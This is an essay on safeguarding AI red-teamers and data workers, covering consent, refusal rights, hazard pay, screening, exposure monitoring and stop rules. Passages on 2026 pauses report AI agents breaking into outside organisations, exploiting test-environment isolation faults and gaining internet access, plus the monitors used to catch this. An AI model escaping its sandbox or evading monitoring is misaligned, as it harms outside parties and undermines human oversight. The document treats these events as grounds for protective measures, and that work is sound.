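A task's title may not reveal what staff will see. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) describes a composite case in which someone accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages to a suicide crisis line. Interviews with 23 people who design such tasks for crowdworkers found no shared standard for disclosing risk. Designers relied on their own assumptions about what counts as harmful, and many thought disclosure would reduce data quality. That concern is reasonable, since a warning may change who takes part. If members of a group targeted by hate speech decline more often, the remaining reviewers may miss some of the abuse. The remedy is to recruit more widely and report who is missing, because hiding the content would mean collecting data from people who had not agreed to see it.

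At the interview, applicants should be able to question someone who does the job, without a manager present. The interviewer should describe a bad week as well as a typical one. Applicants have not yet agreed to see any of the content, so they should get a written description of each type before being shown the AI-generated examples that Zhang and colleagues suggest for new hires.

Organisational psychologists call an honest account of a job's good and bad sides a realistic job preview. In *Umbrella summary*, Graef (2020) reviewed four meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) and found that previews have only a very modest effect on retention. They also lower new employees' expectations, make the role clearer and make the employer seem more honest. In *Implementing realistic job previews and expectation-lowering procedures*, Buckley, Mobbs and colleagues also found lower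 expectations among newly hired telemarketers who had received a preview.

Employers may fear that being honest about the job will drive applicants away. Graef reports that previews make an organisation less attractive, but *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes*, which pooled 40 studies, found that fewer applicants dropped out of recruitment after a preview. None of this research concerned red-teamers, whose work may put off far more people than telemarketing does.

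Talking to someone who does the job seems to work better than reading about it. In an experiment with 164 bank tellers, those who had heard about the job from a working teller were substantially less likely to leave in the first three months, while a brochure made no significant difference. There was no sign that the conversations worked by prompting unsuitable people to withdraw, so an employer cannot count on them to filter out people the work would harm.

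The most recent meta-analysis in Graef's review found that previews reduce turnover slightly more when employers give them shortly after hiring. For consent, however, the first preview has to come before the person accepts the job, though the employer can repeat it after hiring. Retention is also a poor measure of success here, because an honest interview that leads three people to turn down the job may have worked as intended.

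The contract should include the risk statement and name the kinds of material that the employer may assign without asking again. Such a clause would have required Singh's employer to get her agreement before moving her from scam messages to material involving child abuse. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, found that many data workers have no written terms.

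### Briefings, warnings and reminders

Before each project, the briefing should cover its purpose, the worst material testers are likely to meet, the limits, the protective tools and the name of the person who can stop the work. It should also cover any legal restrictions and what to do if an output goes beyond what the team expected. Testers should have time to think before deciding whether to take part, and should give their answer in private. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that workers at Outlier, a platform for AI training tasks, mostly received no pay for training and meetings. Workers who aren't paid for briefings lose money by listening carefully, so briefings have to be paid.

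Content warnings do not protect people as a briefing might be expected to. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2024) pooled the research on notices about distressing material. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, nine of the 12 studies measured distress after viewing, and warnings made no difference to it. In five studies, people who saw a warning were more anxious before viewing the material. Warnings did not generally make people avoid the material, and in some circumstances people became more likely to look.

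People seem to overestimate how much they will heed a warning. In *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material. But in a week-long diary study of 261 people aged 17 to 25, nearly 90% of those who saw warnings chose to look (Flinders University, *Curiosity killed the trigger warning*, 2025). Those with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to stay away. Victoria Bridgland, who led the study, thinks short, vague warnings make people curious about what they are missing. If so, such warnings may work especially badly on red-teamers, whose job rewards curiosity.

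These studies mostly tested brief notices on people who were free to look away, so they are weak evidence about the effect of an hour's conversation with an employee. They still give good reason not to count a warning as a protective measure when estimating residual risk. A warning is mainly useful for letting a person decide whether to see the item, which requires specific information and an easy alternative, such as a button that swaps the item for another. A briefing should also teach people what to do if they react badly, which most warnings omit.

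Medical teachers interviewed for *Applying Trauma‐Informed Principles to Support Learner Engagement and Wellbeing* gave students advance notice and let them leave the room and come back. They also worried that warnings shift responsibility onto the student. A manager could likewise shift responsibility onto a tester by treating "you were warned" as an answer to a complaint.

Reminders should be rarer than briefings. *Trigger warnings in medical student education* describes the concern that students who see warnings everywhere will start to ignore them. Staff who get a reminder before every batch of images could start to ignore those too. Employers should send one only when something has changed, such as when a project moves from text to video, when testers start using a model without its safeguards, or when better screening software leaves people with worse material. The reminder should state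 what is new, whether the limits still apply, and how to decline. If the change goes beyond what the contract allows, the employer needs a new agreement.

### A sample passage

The following passage is for a red-teamer who tests an image model for graphic violence. Everything in it, including the figures and procedures, is invented except the survey results.

> You will write prompts meant to make the model produce realistic pictures of injury, torture and death, and you will look at some of the results. People who do similar work have reported nightmares, unwanted mental images, low mood and a more fearful view of others. In two surveys of content moderators, 24% and 35% had moderate-to-severe distress. The work may not have caused all of it, and nobody has measured the rate for this role. We do not know of a safe amount. You will spend no more than two and a half hours a week on these images,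 over no more than two days. Each image will appear small and in grey until you choose to reveal it. Never try to make a sexual image of a child. If one appears, stop, do not run the prompt again, and phone the duty lawyer. You may refuse this project, skip any item or stop partway through, without giving a reason. We will give you accuracy testing at the same pay, and your refusal will not affect your appraisal or contract renewal. You may tell a doctor, therapist or lawyer what kind of work you do and how it affects you. By signing, you confirm that you have read this statement, but you do not give up any legal right. We will review this statement on 1 March, or sooner if the material changes.

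A warning that "some people may find the content upsetting", which an employer might prefer, would not help a reader compare this job with another. The employer has to state in the passage that the survey figures are imprecise and come from a different job.

### What makes agreement real

A signature doesn't show that a tester understood what they agreed to, so the person giving the briefing can ask them to explain, in their own words, what they might see and what would happen if they refused. Flory and Emanuel (2004) reviewed ways to improve understanding among people joining medical research and found that extra time talking one-to-one seemed to help more than videos or better forms.

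A tester who refuses also needs other work to do. The employer should find that work before asking the tester to accept the risk, so that the tester doesn't have to guess whether refusing means sitting idle. The alternative should use similar skills and offer similar chances of promotion. Sorting invoices, for example, would be a weak alternative for a malware specialist who doesn't want to view violent images.

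Penalties for refusal can be informal. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red-teamer's suggested motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." On a team with that attitude, someone who declines the worst project may look less able, even if nobody criticises them. Managers can reduce the pressure by asking each person separately and giving the project leader only a list of who is available. Someone outside the team should also compare the pay, appraisals and contract renewals of people who refused with those of people who accepted, although this comparison will rarely prove anything in a small team.

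Testers must be able to withdraw partway through a session and still receive full pay for it. Withdrawing spares them any more disturbing images, but it does little for a biologist who has already read a weapons protocol. For that work, deciding whether to take part before opening the first file matters far more than the right to leave, and the briefing should explain how long the restrictions on the biologist will last.

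These conditions are hardest to meet for contractors. The Pulitzer Center monitored job postings from Mindrift, a platform that recruits freelancers for AI work, from March to July 2025. It found that Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task and does not guarantee any tasks. Some workers waited months without one. Someone paid this way loses money by skipping an item, and if no tasks appear the following week, they cannot tell whether the platform is punishing them or has no work. A developer can address the lost pay by paying for the whole session, whatever the worker skips. It can address the uncertainty about punishment by guaranteeing a minimum amount of work and checking whether allocations fall after refusals.

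Visa holders who refuse work may risk their right to stay in the country as well as their wages. A worker in the US on an H-1B visa, which is tied to a sponsoring employer, usually has up to 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A promise not to dismiss anyone for refusing is therefore more useful to that worker if it is in the contract and someone other than the line manager handles refusals.

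Nearly everyone works because they need money. If that need invalidated consent, poor people could never validly agree to a difficult job, and employers might hire only people who were comfortably off. The Indian labelling jobs give some women a rare chance to earn without leaving home. An employer can keep offering those jobs while guaranteeing that a worker's income does not depend on accepting a particular hazardous task. If it can't afford that guarantee, it should give the task to people whose income it can protect.

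Secrecy may prevent a company from telling an applicant which model it is testing or what it fears the model can do, but the company can usually still describe the type of content, its severity and the restrictions that follow. For sensitive roles, it could give more detail in a second, paid interview, after the applicant signs a short confidentiality agreement and before they resign from their current job. If the company still cannot disclose enough for the applicant to judge the risk, it should not treat their acceptance as informed. Secrecy also makes broken promises harder to discover. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, found it nearly impossible to assess data workers' conditions from outside.

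### The legal right to refuse

The law protects some refusals to work, but mostly when the danger is sudden and physical. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to walk on a mesh screen high above the floor, where a colleague had recently fallen to his death. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected them. It applies when a worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative, and has no time to get the danger corrected through the usual enforcement channels. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to fix the danger. The regulation bars retaliation but doesn't require the employer to pay workers for the work they refuse.

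American employees who refuse together may have wider protection under the National Labor Relations Act, which covers joint action over working conditions and does not require a threat to life. However, the Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors. Employees may also lose its protection if they refuse one kind of task while carrying on with the rest, which is the kind of refusal a tester is most likely to want.

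British law protects people who leave or refuse to return to a workplace because they reasonably believe they face "serious and imminent" danger that they cannot avert. Since 2021, protection from penalties short of dismissal has also covered some people who are not employees, though not the genuinely self-employed. The EU directive on workplace safety protects workers who leave when there is "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger".

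Rules that let staff refuse work when they reasonably fear imminent danger suit a laboratory worker whose ventilation has failed. A tester who has slept badly for six weeks would struggle to show that the next image is an imminent danger, even if another month of such images would make the tester ill. A doctor's warning might strengthen the case, but by then some harm has probably occurred. An organisation should therefore write a broader right to refuse into its own contracts, which staff can use without having to show danger or get anyone to agree that their fear is reasonable.

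Many US states let employees sue an employer that dismisses them for refusing to commit a crime. A tester dismissed for refusing to generate illegal images may therefore have a stronger claim than one dismissed for refusing to view images that are horrifying but legal.

### Raising concerns

A worker who reports a problem may need protection even if they keep doing the work. In September 2025 GlobalLogic, a contractor that helped train Google's Gemini models, dismissed almost 250 people after several had complained about pay and conditions, according to CTV News' *Gruelling low paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. The timing does not prove that the complaints caused the dismissals, but other workers could easily draw that conclusion and stay quiet.

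California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most capable AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates. But the law is mainly about risks to the public. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and leaves out contractors. Their report must concern either a breach of the law itself or a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. A tester could rely on SB 53 to report that managers had ignored evidence that a model could help with a biological weapon, but generally not to report that managers had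 doubled the hours everyone spent viewing torture images.

Ordinary employment law is more useful for the second report. California protects employees who complain about unsafe conditions and bars employers from requiring silence about working conditions. Federal law also forbids retaliation for safety complaints, although an employee has only 30 days to ask the regulator to act.

British whistleblowing law covers reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, if the worker reasonably believes that the report is in the public interest. It voids any contract term to the extent that the term would prevent a protected report. The protection does not apply if making the report is a crime, which matters to government evaluators who handle official secrets. The EU's whistleblowing directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, but its list of subjects leaves out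 workplace safety, so protection for reports about it depends on whether the member state has added that subject.

The Indian labellers described by The Week have strict confidentiality agreements and often cannot talk to friends or family about what they see. A company has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as a working attack method, but its agreement should distinguish dangerous details from working conditions. A tester should be free to tell a regulator "we exceeded the limit on violent images for five weeks" without including the images or prompts. The agreement should expressly allow staff to report to regulators and police, get confidential legal advice, and discuss pay and conditions with colleagues. In the US, federal law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or official solely to report a suspected breach of the law.

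### Extra pay for hazardous work

Fairness is one argument for hazard pay, since testers who accept a risk that benefits the company and the public should share in the benefit. Monsumi Murmu, another worker in the Siasat Daily's account, views at least 800 violent or abusive videos and images a day for roughly 20,000 rupees a month. If her employer refused her a supplement in case it tempted her to take risks, she would view the same images for less money. Extra pay also gives the employer a financial reason to expose fewer people.

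The worry is undue inducement, in which an offer is so attractive that people ignore or misjudge the risk. Halpern and colleagues (2021) tested this by randomly varying the payments they offered patients for joining two real medical trials, up to $500. Larger payments increased enrolment in one trial, but the researchers found no evidence that money made people less sensitive to risk. This is reassuring about single payments for fairly safe studies, but it is weaker evidence about a monthly supplement that a family comes to need for rent.

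Hazard pay may cause harm later, when a tester wants to stop but would lose a fifth of their income. Paying by the hour or item makes this worse by rewarding each extra exposure. Staff can also lose money because a protective measure worked. US federal agencies, for example, can pay up to 25% extra for hazardous duties, but must stop the payment when precautions make the risk insignificant.

On balance, an organisation should pay a supplement for these roles but make it a fixed part of the salary. Testers should keep it when they skip items, ask for a lower personal limit or take a break from the material, and for some months after they leave the role. Some people may then collect the supplement while doing little hazardous work, but that is a smaller problem than giving testers a financial reason to hide symptoms. The supplement must never be used to justify a higher exposure limit, because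 money does not make an image less harmful.

### Screening applicants

No test of applicants' vulnerability is accurate enough to let employers hire only those who will cope. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 200 applicants would become seriously distressed in the job, and that a questionnaire correctly flags 70% of them but wrongly flags 30% of the other 150. Of the 80 applicants it excluded, 45 would have coped. Of the 120 who passed, 15 would still become seriously distressed, and their managers might watch them less carefully because they had passed.

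Evidence from the armed forces is discouraging too. Rona and colleagues (2006) followed British service personnel who completed a mental health questionnaire before the Iraq war and concluded that screening would not have reduced later illness or predicted PTSD. Soldiers face different dangers from testers, but the armed forces had more people and more experience of trauma than any AI company has.

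Discrimination law also restricts screening. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer generally cannot ask about an applicant's disabilities or require a medical examination before making a conditional job offer. After the offer it can do both if it treats everyone entering that type of job alike, but it can withdraw the offer because of a disability only if the reason is job-related and consistent with business necessity. British law also largely bans health questions before a job offer, and requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people. An employer that rejects everyone with a history of depression would probably break the law in both countries.

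An employer's wish to protect staff is not enough to justify excluding some of them from hazardous work. Johnson Controls, an American battery maker, barred women from jobs with high exposure to lead unless they could prove they were infertile. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful sex discrimination, and that parents should make decisions about the welfare of their future children. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should not keep new mothers off abuse-related work just because a manager assumes they will find it harder.

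A questionnaire is better used to help applicants decide for themselves whether to take the work. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that employers should ask new workers what they are comfortable with and offer other assignments. After the job offer, the employer could provide a private self-assessment and a paid conversation with an independent clinician. The clinician would report nothing to the employer except a recommended adjustment, and only if the worker agrees. The diary study of warnings suggests that some vulnerable people will still choose the work, so those who go through this process need the same limits and right to stop as everyone else.

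## Monitoring, stopping work and revising the limits

A tester who agrees to a risk statement relies on the employer to keep exposure within the limits, so the employer has to measure it. Software can do most of this by recording when a tester opens an output, the output's severity label, whether the tester removed the blur, and how long a conversation with one persona lasts. It can also add up a tester's weighted hours across all projects, and warn both the tester and whoever assigns the work when 80% of the week's limit has been used. Testers need to add what the software misses, such as an hour spent working out how a trafficker would approach a victim, and correct any label that understates what they saw.

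The log should also record total working hours. Workers at OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC that work could exceed 90 hours a week in the busiest periods before a release, according to Digital Trends' *Tech giants are gaga over AI*. These workers were not necessarily testers. But someone who views violent images for two and a half hours in a 90-hour week has far less time to recover than someone who does so in a 40-hour week, and a log of exposure alone would show the same figure for both.

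### Other signs of harm

Sick leave can reveal problems that an exposure log, such as a count of disturbing images, misses. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute were on sick leave and having counselling for stress. The South Korean broadcaster SBS retold the story in *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*. Sources blamed tight schedules for testing unreleased models, along with worry about how fast AI was advancing. A former researcher at the institute said that people working on cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially alarmed. These accounts are anonymous and give no rate of illness, but they cast some doubt on the assumption that experts who read technical outputs are under no more strain than other office workers.

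Refusals and resignations are harder to interpret. If more people decline a project, the material may have become worse, or staff may have started to believe the promise that refusing will not be held against them. The organisation can record the date and project of each refusal without asking for a reason, and have someone outside the team look into any sudden change. That person can also interview staff who leave, who may speak more openly once they no longer need a good appraisal.

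Organisations can search for near misses as well as wait for staff to report them. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the search found that models had used various faults in the isolation of test environments, though none had led to a breach of outside systems. Staff might not have known about those faults, so they might never have reported them.

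### What a questionnaire can detect

Screening questionnaires are used to score people's symptoms and identify anyone above a cut-off for further assessment. One of the most widely used for trauma is the PCL-5, which lists 20 symptoms of PTSD. People rate how much each has bothered them in the past month from 0 to 4, for a maximum score of 80. Researchers often use a cut-off of about 31 to 33 for probable PTSD, but only a clinical interview can establish a diagnosis. The questions refer to a stressful experience, and a tester who has seen only synthetic images may think they do not apply, so the instructions should state that material seen at work counts.

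Measuring burnout requires a different questionnaire, usually one covering exhaustion, cynicism and feeling ineffective. The World Health Organization classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon rather than a medical condition, and no cut-off score separates people who have it from people who do not. The scores are better for tracking a team over time than for identifying individuals with burnout.

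Even an accurate questionnaire produces many false alarms when few people are ill. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of an organisation's 200 testers have PTSD, and that the questionnaire correctly flags 80% of people with PTSD and correctly clears 90% of people without it. It would flag 8 testers who have PTSD and 19 who do not.

| | Has PTSD | Does not have PTSD | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
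| Flagged | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Of the 27 people flagged, 19 (70%) do not have PTSD. If 50 of the 200 had it, the same questionnaire would flag 40 of them and 15 others, so only 27% of the positives would be false. The questionnaire is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second there are fewer healthy people to flag by mistake.

The 27 positives make up 13.5% of staff, almost three times the true PTSD rate of 5%. A manager would be mistaken to treat that figure as the PTSD rate or to move all 27 people off their projects. A high score should lead to a prompt conversation with a clinician, who may find depression, trouble at home or nothing in particular. The questionnaire also missed two people with PTSD, so anyone should be able to see the clinician, whatever their score.

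### Who sees the answers

People answer differently when their employer can identify them. Warner and colleagues (2011) compared American soldiers' answers in routine screening after a tour in Iraq with their answers in an anonymous survey. Reports of depression, PTSD and suicidal thoughts were two to four times as common in the anonymous survey. Testers do not face military discipline, but a contractor who wants an agreement renewed next month has an obvious reason to hide problems such as poor sleep.

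An outside health provider should therefore hold the questionnaires. The project manager needs to know how many hours of exposure each person has left, but not who scored above the cut-off. If the provider thinks someone should stop, it can tell the manager, without giving a reason, that the person is unavailable for that kind of work. The organisation also has to say in advance when the provider would break confidentiality, for example if someone's life were in immediate danger.

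Group results can identify people too. If a five-person team's average score jumps when one member returns from leave, colleagues can guess whose answers caused the change. The provider could report results only for groups of ten or more, combining results from small teams or several quarters to reach that number. A problem in one team would then take longer to show up in the reported figures, so the provider also needs authority to raise an alarm about a small team without publishing its scores.

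Participation should be voluntary. In the United States, an employer that requires current staff to answer medical questions generally has to show that the questions are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Some people will decline, probably including some who are unwell, so a low response rate is itself a warning sign. An anonymous annual survey would give a rough idea of how much people withhold from the confidential questionnaire.

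### Rules for stopping

Records protect staff only if someone is required to act on them. The stop rules below are examples, and each organisation would need to choose its own conditions.

| What stops | Conditions | Who may stop it | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's hazardous work | The person reaches the weekly limit, has had unwanted images in mind for several days, or wants to stop | The tester, the manager or the health staff | The tester, when the new week begins; after symptoms, the tester and a clinician together |
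| A project | An output may be illegal, an agent gets outside its test network, a protective tool fails, or two testers develop symptoms in the same month | Anyone working on it, including contractors | A manager from elsewhere, with the legal, security or health specialist concerned |
| A class of work, such as all cyber tests with internet access | Two projects have the same failure, or a safeguard they share turns out to be faulty | The head of health, security or legal affairs, or the workers' representatives | A senior executive outside the projects, with the agreement of whoever stopped the work |

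Health staff can stop a project because of symptoms without telling its manager who has them. Everyone on the project should still be paid for the hours they expected to work, since otherwise a contractor who reports a problem would cause every colleague to lose pay.

The rules also need to cover what happens while people are unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when unsure would also suit a tester who suspects that a batch contains illegal images.

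Half an hour is not long, though, and people who want the work to continue may persuade themselves that an alert is false. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about its training environments, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. An organisation can also require a written reason for each dismissal and have someone with no stake in the project check a sample.

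If any contractor can halt a project, some halts will be unnecessary, and a few people may use the power to settle a quarrel. Deciding quickly whether to restart limits the damage. If an outside manager and a specialist must review each halt within one working day, a false alarm delays the project by a day, which is usually a minor harm compared with an illegal image or a break-in.

### What the pauses of 2026 changed for staff

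Anthropic and OpenAI stopped whole classes of work in the summer of 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for what it does). By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of the training, but some environments remained paused pending human review.

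OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided separately for each workload whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed in advance to pausing development if a model reached its "Critical" level of risk. In August, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level. The company gave both Astra and the break-in as reasons for slowing down, so it is hard to tell how much the written commitment contributed.

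Another agent gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed training and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement). This time the models would train without internet access until the company thought its safeguards were adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

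Some of these measures probably made testers safer. Under Anthropic's new practices, evaluators check that the test environment is sealed before every evaluation, and software blocks any attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. A tester who leaves agents running overnight is now less likely to find that the agents have attacked a company, or to take the blame for it.

Other measures require people to review the paused environments by hand, supervise models as they try to break out of test systems, and answer OpenAI's alerts. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before it could return to its usual work. The company did not say whether the engineers had a choice. Neither company said in its August announcement how it staffed the new duties, whether alerts woke people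 at night, or how many hours anyone worked.

Those announcements contain nothing about exposure limits, renewed consent, sick leave or counselling. Anthropic's pause also affected outside evaluators, and the company did not say whether their contractors were still paid. The measures dealt with cyberattacks and with models that use tools, so people who view violent images or role-play as abusers may have carried on as before. This doesn't prove neglect, since the companies were writing about the dangers of their models and may have looked after their staff privately. But these pauses are not evidence that stopping work protects testers' health.

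A pause can make things worse if the deadline doesn't move. If a four-week test stops for 11 days, the reviewers have 17 days left to do 28 days' work and would have to go at about 1.65 times the planned pace. Someone scheduled for 5 weighted hours a week would need to do more than 8. The launch date should move by at least the length of the stop, unless the organisation cuts the sample or finds more reviewers. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI had adopted safety requirements by November that could delay releases, but it is not known whether this gave testers more time.

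### Events that force a review

A risk statement should have a fixed review date, but some changes require an earlier review. When a project moves from text to images or video, the risk estimate behind the old limit no longer fits, and work in the new format should not begin until someone has made a new estimate. A more capable model also needs a review, even if its format is the same, because its instructions for making a weapon may actually work, or its violent scenes may look real when the previous model's looked like cartoons.

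When AI agents run autonomously for longer, they can fail in new ways and give staff more to read. During limited internal use of a model trained to work on a task for a long time, OpenAI found new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, paused access, and built new evaluations (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). An agent that works through the night also produces longer transcripts, triggers alerts outside office hours, and has more time to cause damage that its supervisors may have to answer for.

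A change in the law that makes an output illegal may require work to stop immediately. A change may also allow work that the organisation had prohibited, but the organisation must still estimate the psychological risk of the newly legal material, even after a lawyer approves the work. Any serious incident should also prompt a review of similar projects, including those that have had no incidents.

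When several people refuse the same work, that is evidence that the organisation's estimate of the risk is wrong. The risk statement should define "several", because otherwise a manager can explain away each new refusal. Two refusals of the same project within three months might be enough in a team of ten. Some objections will not appear as formal refusals. After Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI, staff at several companies discussed their concerns in encrypted chats and private dinners, and some urged executives to pause development (The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026)). Their objections were mainly about danger to the public, which requires a separate decision from the risk to staff. But people who object to the purpose of their hazardous work may be at risk of moral injury if they continue, so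 a joint letter should trigger a review just as refusals do.

### How limits drift upwards

Limits can rise without anybody deciding to raise them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. The damage departed from the design, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

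Exceptions to an exposure limit can gain acceptance in the same way. If each week above the limit carried a 5% chance of lasting harm to the tester, ten such weeks would pass without harm about 60% of the time. The manager would then have ten precedents for exceeding the limit, though the risk in each further week would still be 5%.

Limits can loosen in practice even if an organisation never waives them for planned work. It may start to call a late launch an emergency so that the higher reference level applies. Reviewers may also become hardened to the material and rate it as less severe, so that an image which counted double in January counts only once in June. The log would still show 5 weighted hours a week although the real exposure had grown. To detect this change in ratings, new reviewers can rate a few old items from written descriptions and compare their ratings with the original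 ones.

The main safeguard is to require more authority for loosening a limit than for tightening it. A health specialist or project manager acting alone should be able to lower a limit the same day. Raising a limit for future projects should require new evidence and the agreement of everyone who set it. A series of exceptions that caused no harm would not count as new evidence.

AI developers have loosened promises that became inconvenient. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. Even if that argument holds for public risk, it does not apply to staff limits,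 because viewing torture images for ten hours is no safer for a tester when a competitor's testers view them for fifteen.

Limits that are easy to lower and hard to raise may become too strict over time. Each incident would add a restriction, and nobody would make the effort to remove old ones, until useful tests became impossible. The organisation can reduce this problem by giving every emergency restriction a date on which the people who set the limits must confirm or remove it. If they miss the date, the restriction should stay in force so that the limit does not rise through neglect.

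### Telling staff and asking again

The organisation can lower a limit immediately and explain why afterwards. To raise one, it should give notice (two weeks, for example) and state the old and new figures, the evidence for the change, and who approved it. Each person then agrees or declines in private, and anyone who declines keeps the old limit. Contractors get the same notice as employees.

Staff also need a new briefing before work restarts after a stop, because they agreed to the work before they knew about the failure. They need to know what went wrong, what has changed, and whether anyone independent has checked the repair. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the company's October restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after training resumed. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified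 OpenAI's fixes for weaknesses they found in a separate review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Staff should hear this kind of information before they return to work, even if the public announcement comes later.

### After people leave

Symptoms may appear or worsen after a tester has left. PTSD is said to have "delayed expression" when someone does not meet all the criteria until at least six months after the event. Andrews and colleagues (2007) reviewed studies of delayed cases and found that they were rare in people with no earlier symptoms. Delayed cases in which earlier symptoms had worsened or returned were much more common, making up on average 38% of PTSD cases in military studies and 15% in civilian ones. In some veterans the delay lasted years. The people studied had experienced combat, accidents and similar events,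 so these percentages are a poor guide to how many testers would develop delayed PTSD. The link with earlier symptoms is still a reason to pay particular attention to anyone who leaves with mild symptoms.

The provider can offer a confidential check when someone leaves and again after, say, three, six and twelve months. Former staff should be free to decline, since some will want no reminder of the job. Paid treatment needs to last longer than the checks. Two years would be a reasonable minimum, though no study shows that the risk ends then. An employer that can afford more should allow late claims. The offer has to cover contractors and dismissed staff, who are the least likely to ask for help.

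Staff who leave also need a copy of their exposure record, with the hazardous details removed. American employers generally have to keep records of exposure to toxic substances for at least 30 years, because some diseases take decades to appear, but no equivalent rule seems to cover disturbing content. The record could help a doctor understand what happened and could also matter in court. In England people usually have three years to sue for a personal injury, starting from the injury or, if later, from when they knew that it was significant and that the work might have caused it. Without the record, a former tester who becomes ill may spend much of the time left to sue trying to prove what they saw.

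## Judging an organisation's arrangements from outside

Organisations usually keep their exposure logs, stop rules and records of refusals internal, so job applicants, unions, auditors and the charities that pay for evaluations have to judge an organisation by what it publishes and what it will show them on request. An applicant may have time to ask two or three of the questions below, while an auditor can ask for every document.

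### Ten questions

| Question | Document that would answer it | Sign of a hollow answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did a numerical limit exist before the project began, and what does it count? | Dated risk statement and the date of the first session | "We monitor wellbeing", or a limit dated after testing started |
| Who can exceed the limit, and how often did they do so last year? | Log of approvals, with reasons | The project's own manager can approve it |
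| What did the organisation do to reduce exposure before setting the limit? | List of measures considered, and usage figures for tools such as blurring | Counselling is the only measure, or most staff switch the tools off |
| Which tests may staff never run, and who checked that the others are legal? | List of prohibitions and a dated legal opinion for each country | "Our lawyers are comfortable with it" |
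| Do the same limits protect contractors? | Clause in the supplier's contract, and the supplier's exposure logs | A promise that suppliers "care about their people" |
| What did staff know before they agreed? | Job advertisement, briefing and risk statement | A warning that content "may be upsetting" |
| How many people refused work last year, and what happened to them? | Comparison of pay, hours and contract renewals, without names | Nobody has ever refused, or those who did got no other work |
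| Who can see a worker's health answers? | Contract with the health provider | The provider reports to the worker's manager |
| When did somebody last stop a project, and who restarted it? | Stop rules and the log of stops | The project manager restarted it alone |
| What help do people get after they leave? | Terms of aftercare and the confidentiality agreement | Support ends on the last day but secrecy lasts for years |

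Auditors will learn more by following one project from start to finish than by reading policies. They can pick a finished project at random, check whether the risk statement came before the first session, and compare the exposure log with the contractor's invoices. If the contractor billed for 30 hours of reviewing and the log shows 12, the organisation should explain the other 18. But one project is rarely enough. If managers at a large organisation broke the limit in one project out of ten, an auditor who checked five random projects would have a 59% chance of finding no breach. Checking 20 would reduce that chance to 12%.

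Funders also have to consider whether they are creating pressure to exceed the limit. A charity may be doing so if it wants an evaluation finished in four weeks and won't pay for a fifth reviewer. It can make its grant conditional on a limit, but then it should pay for the extra time the limit requires.

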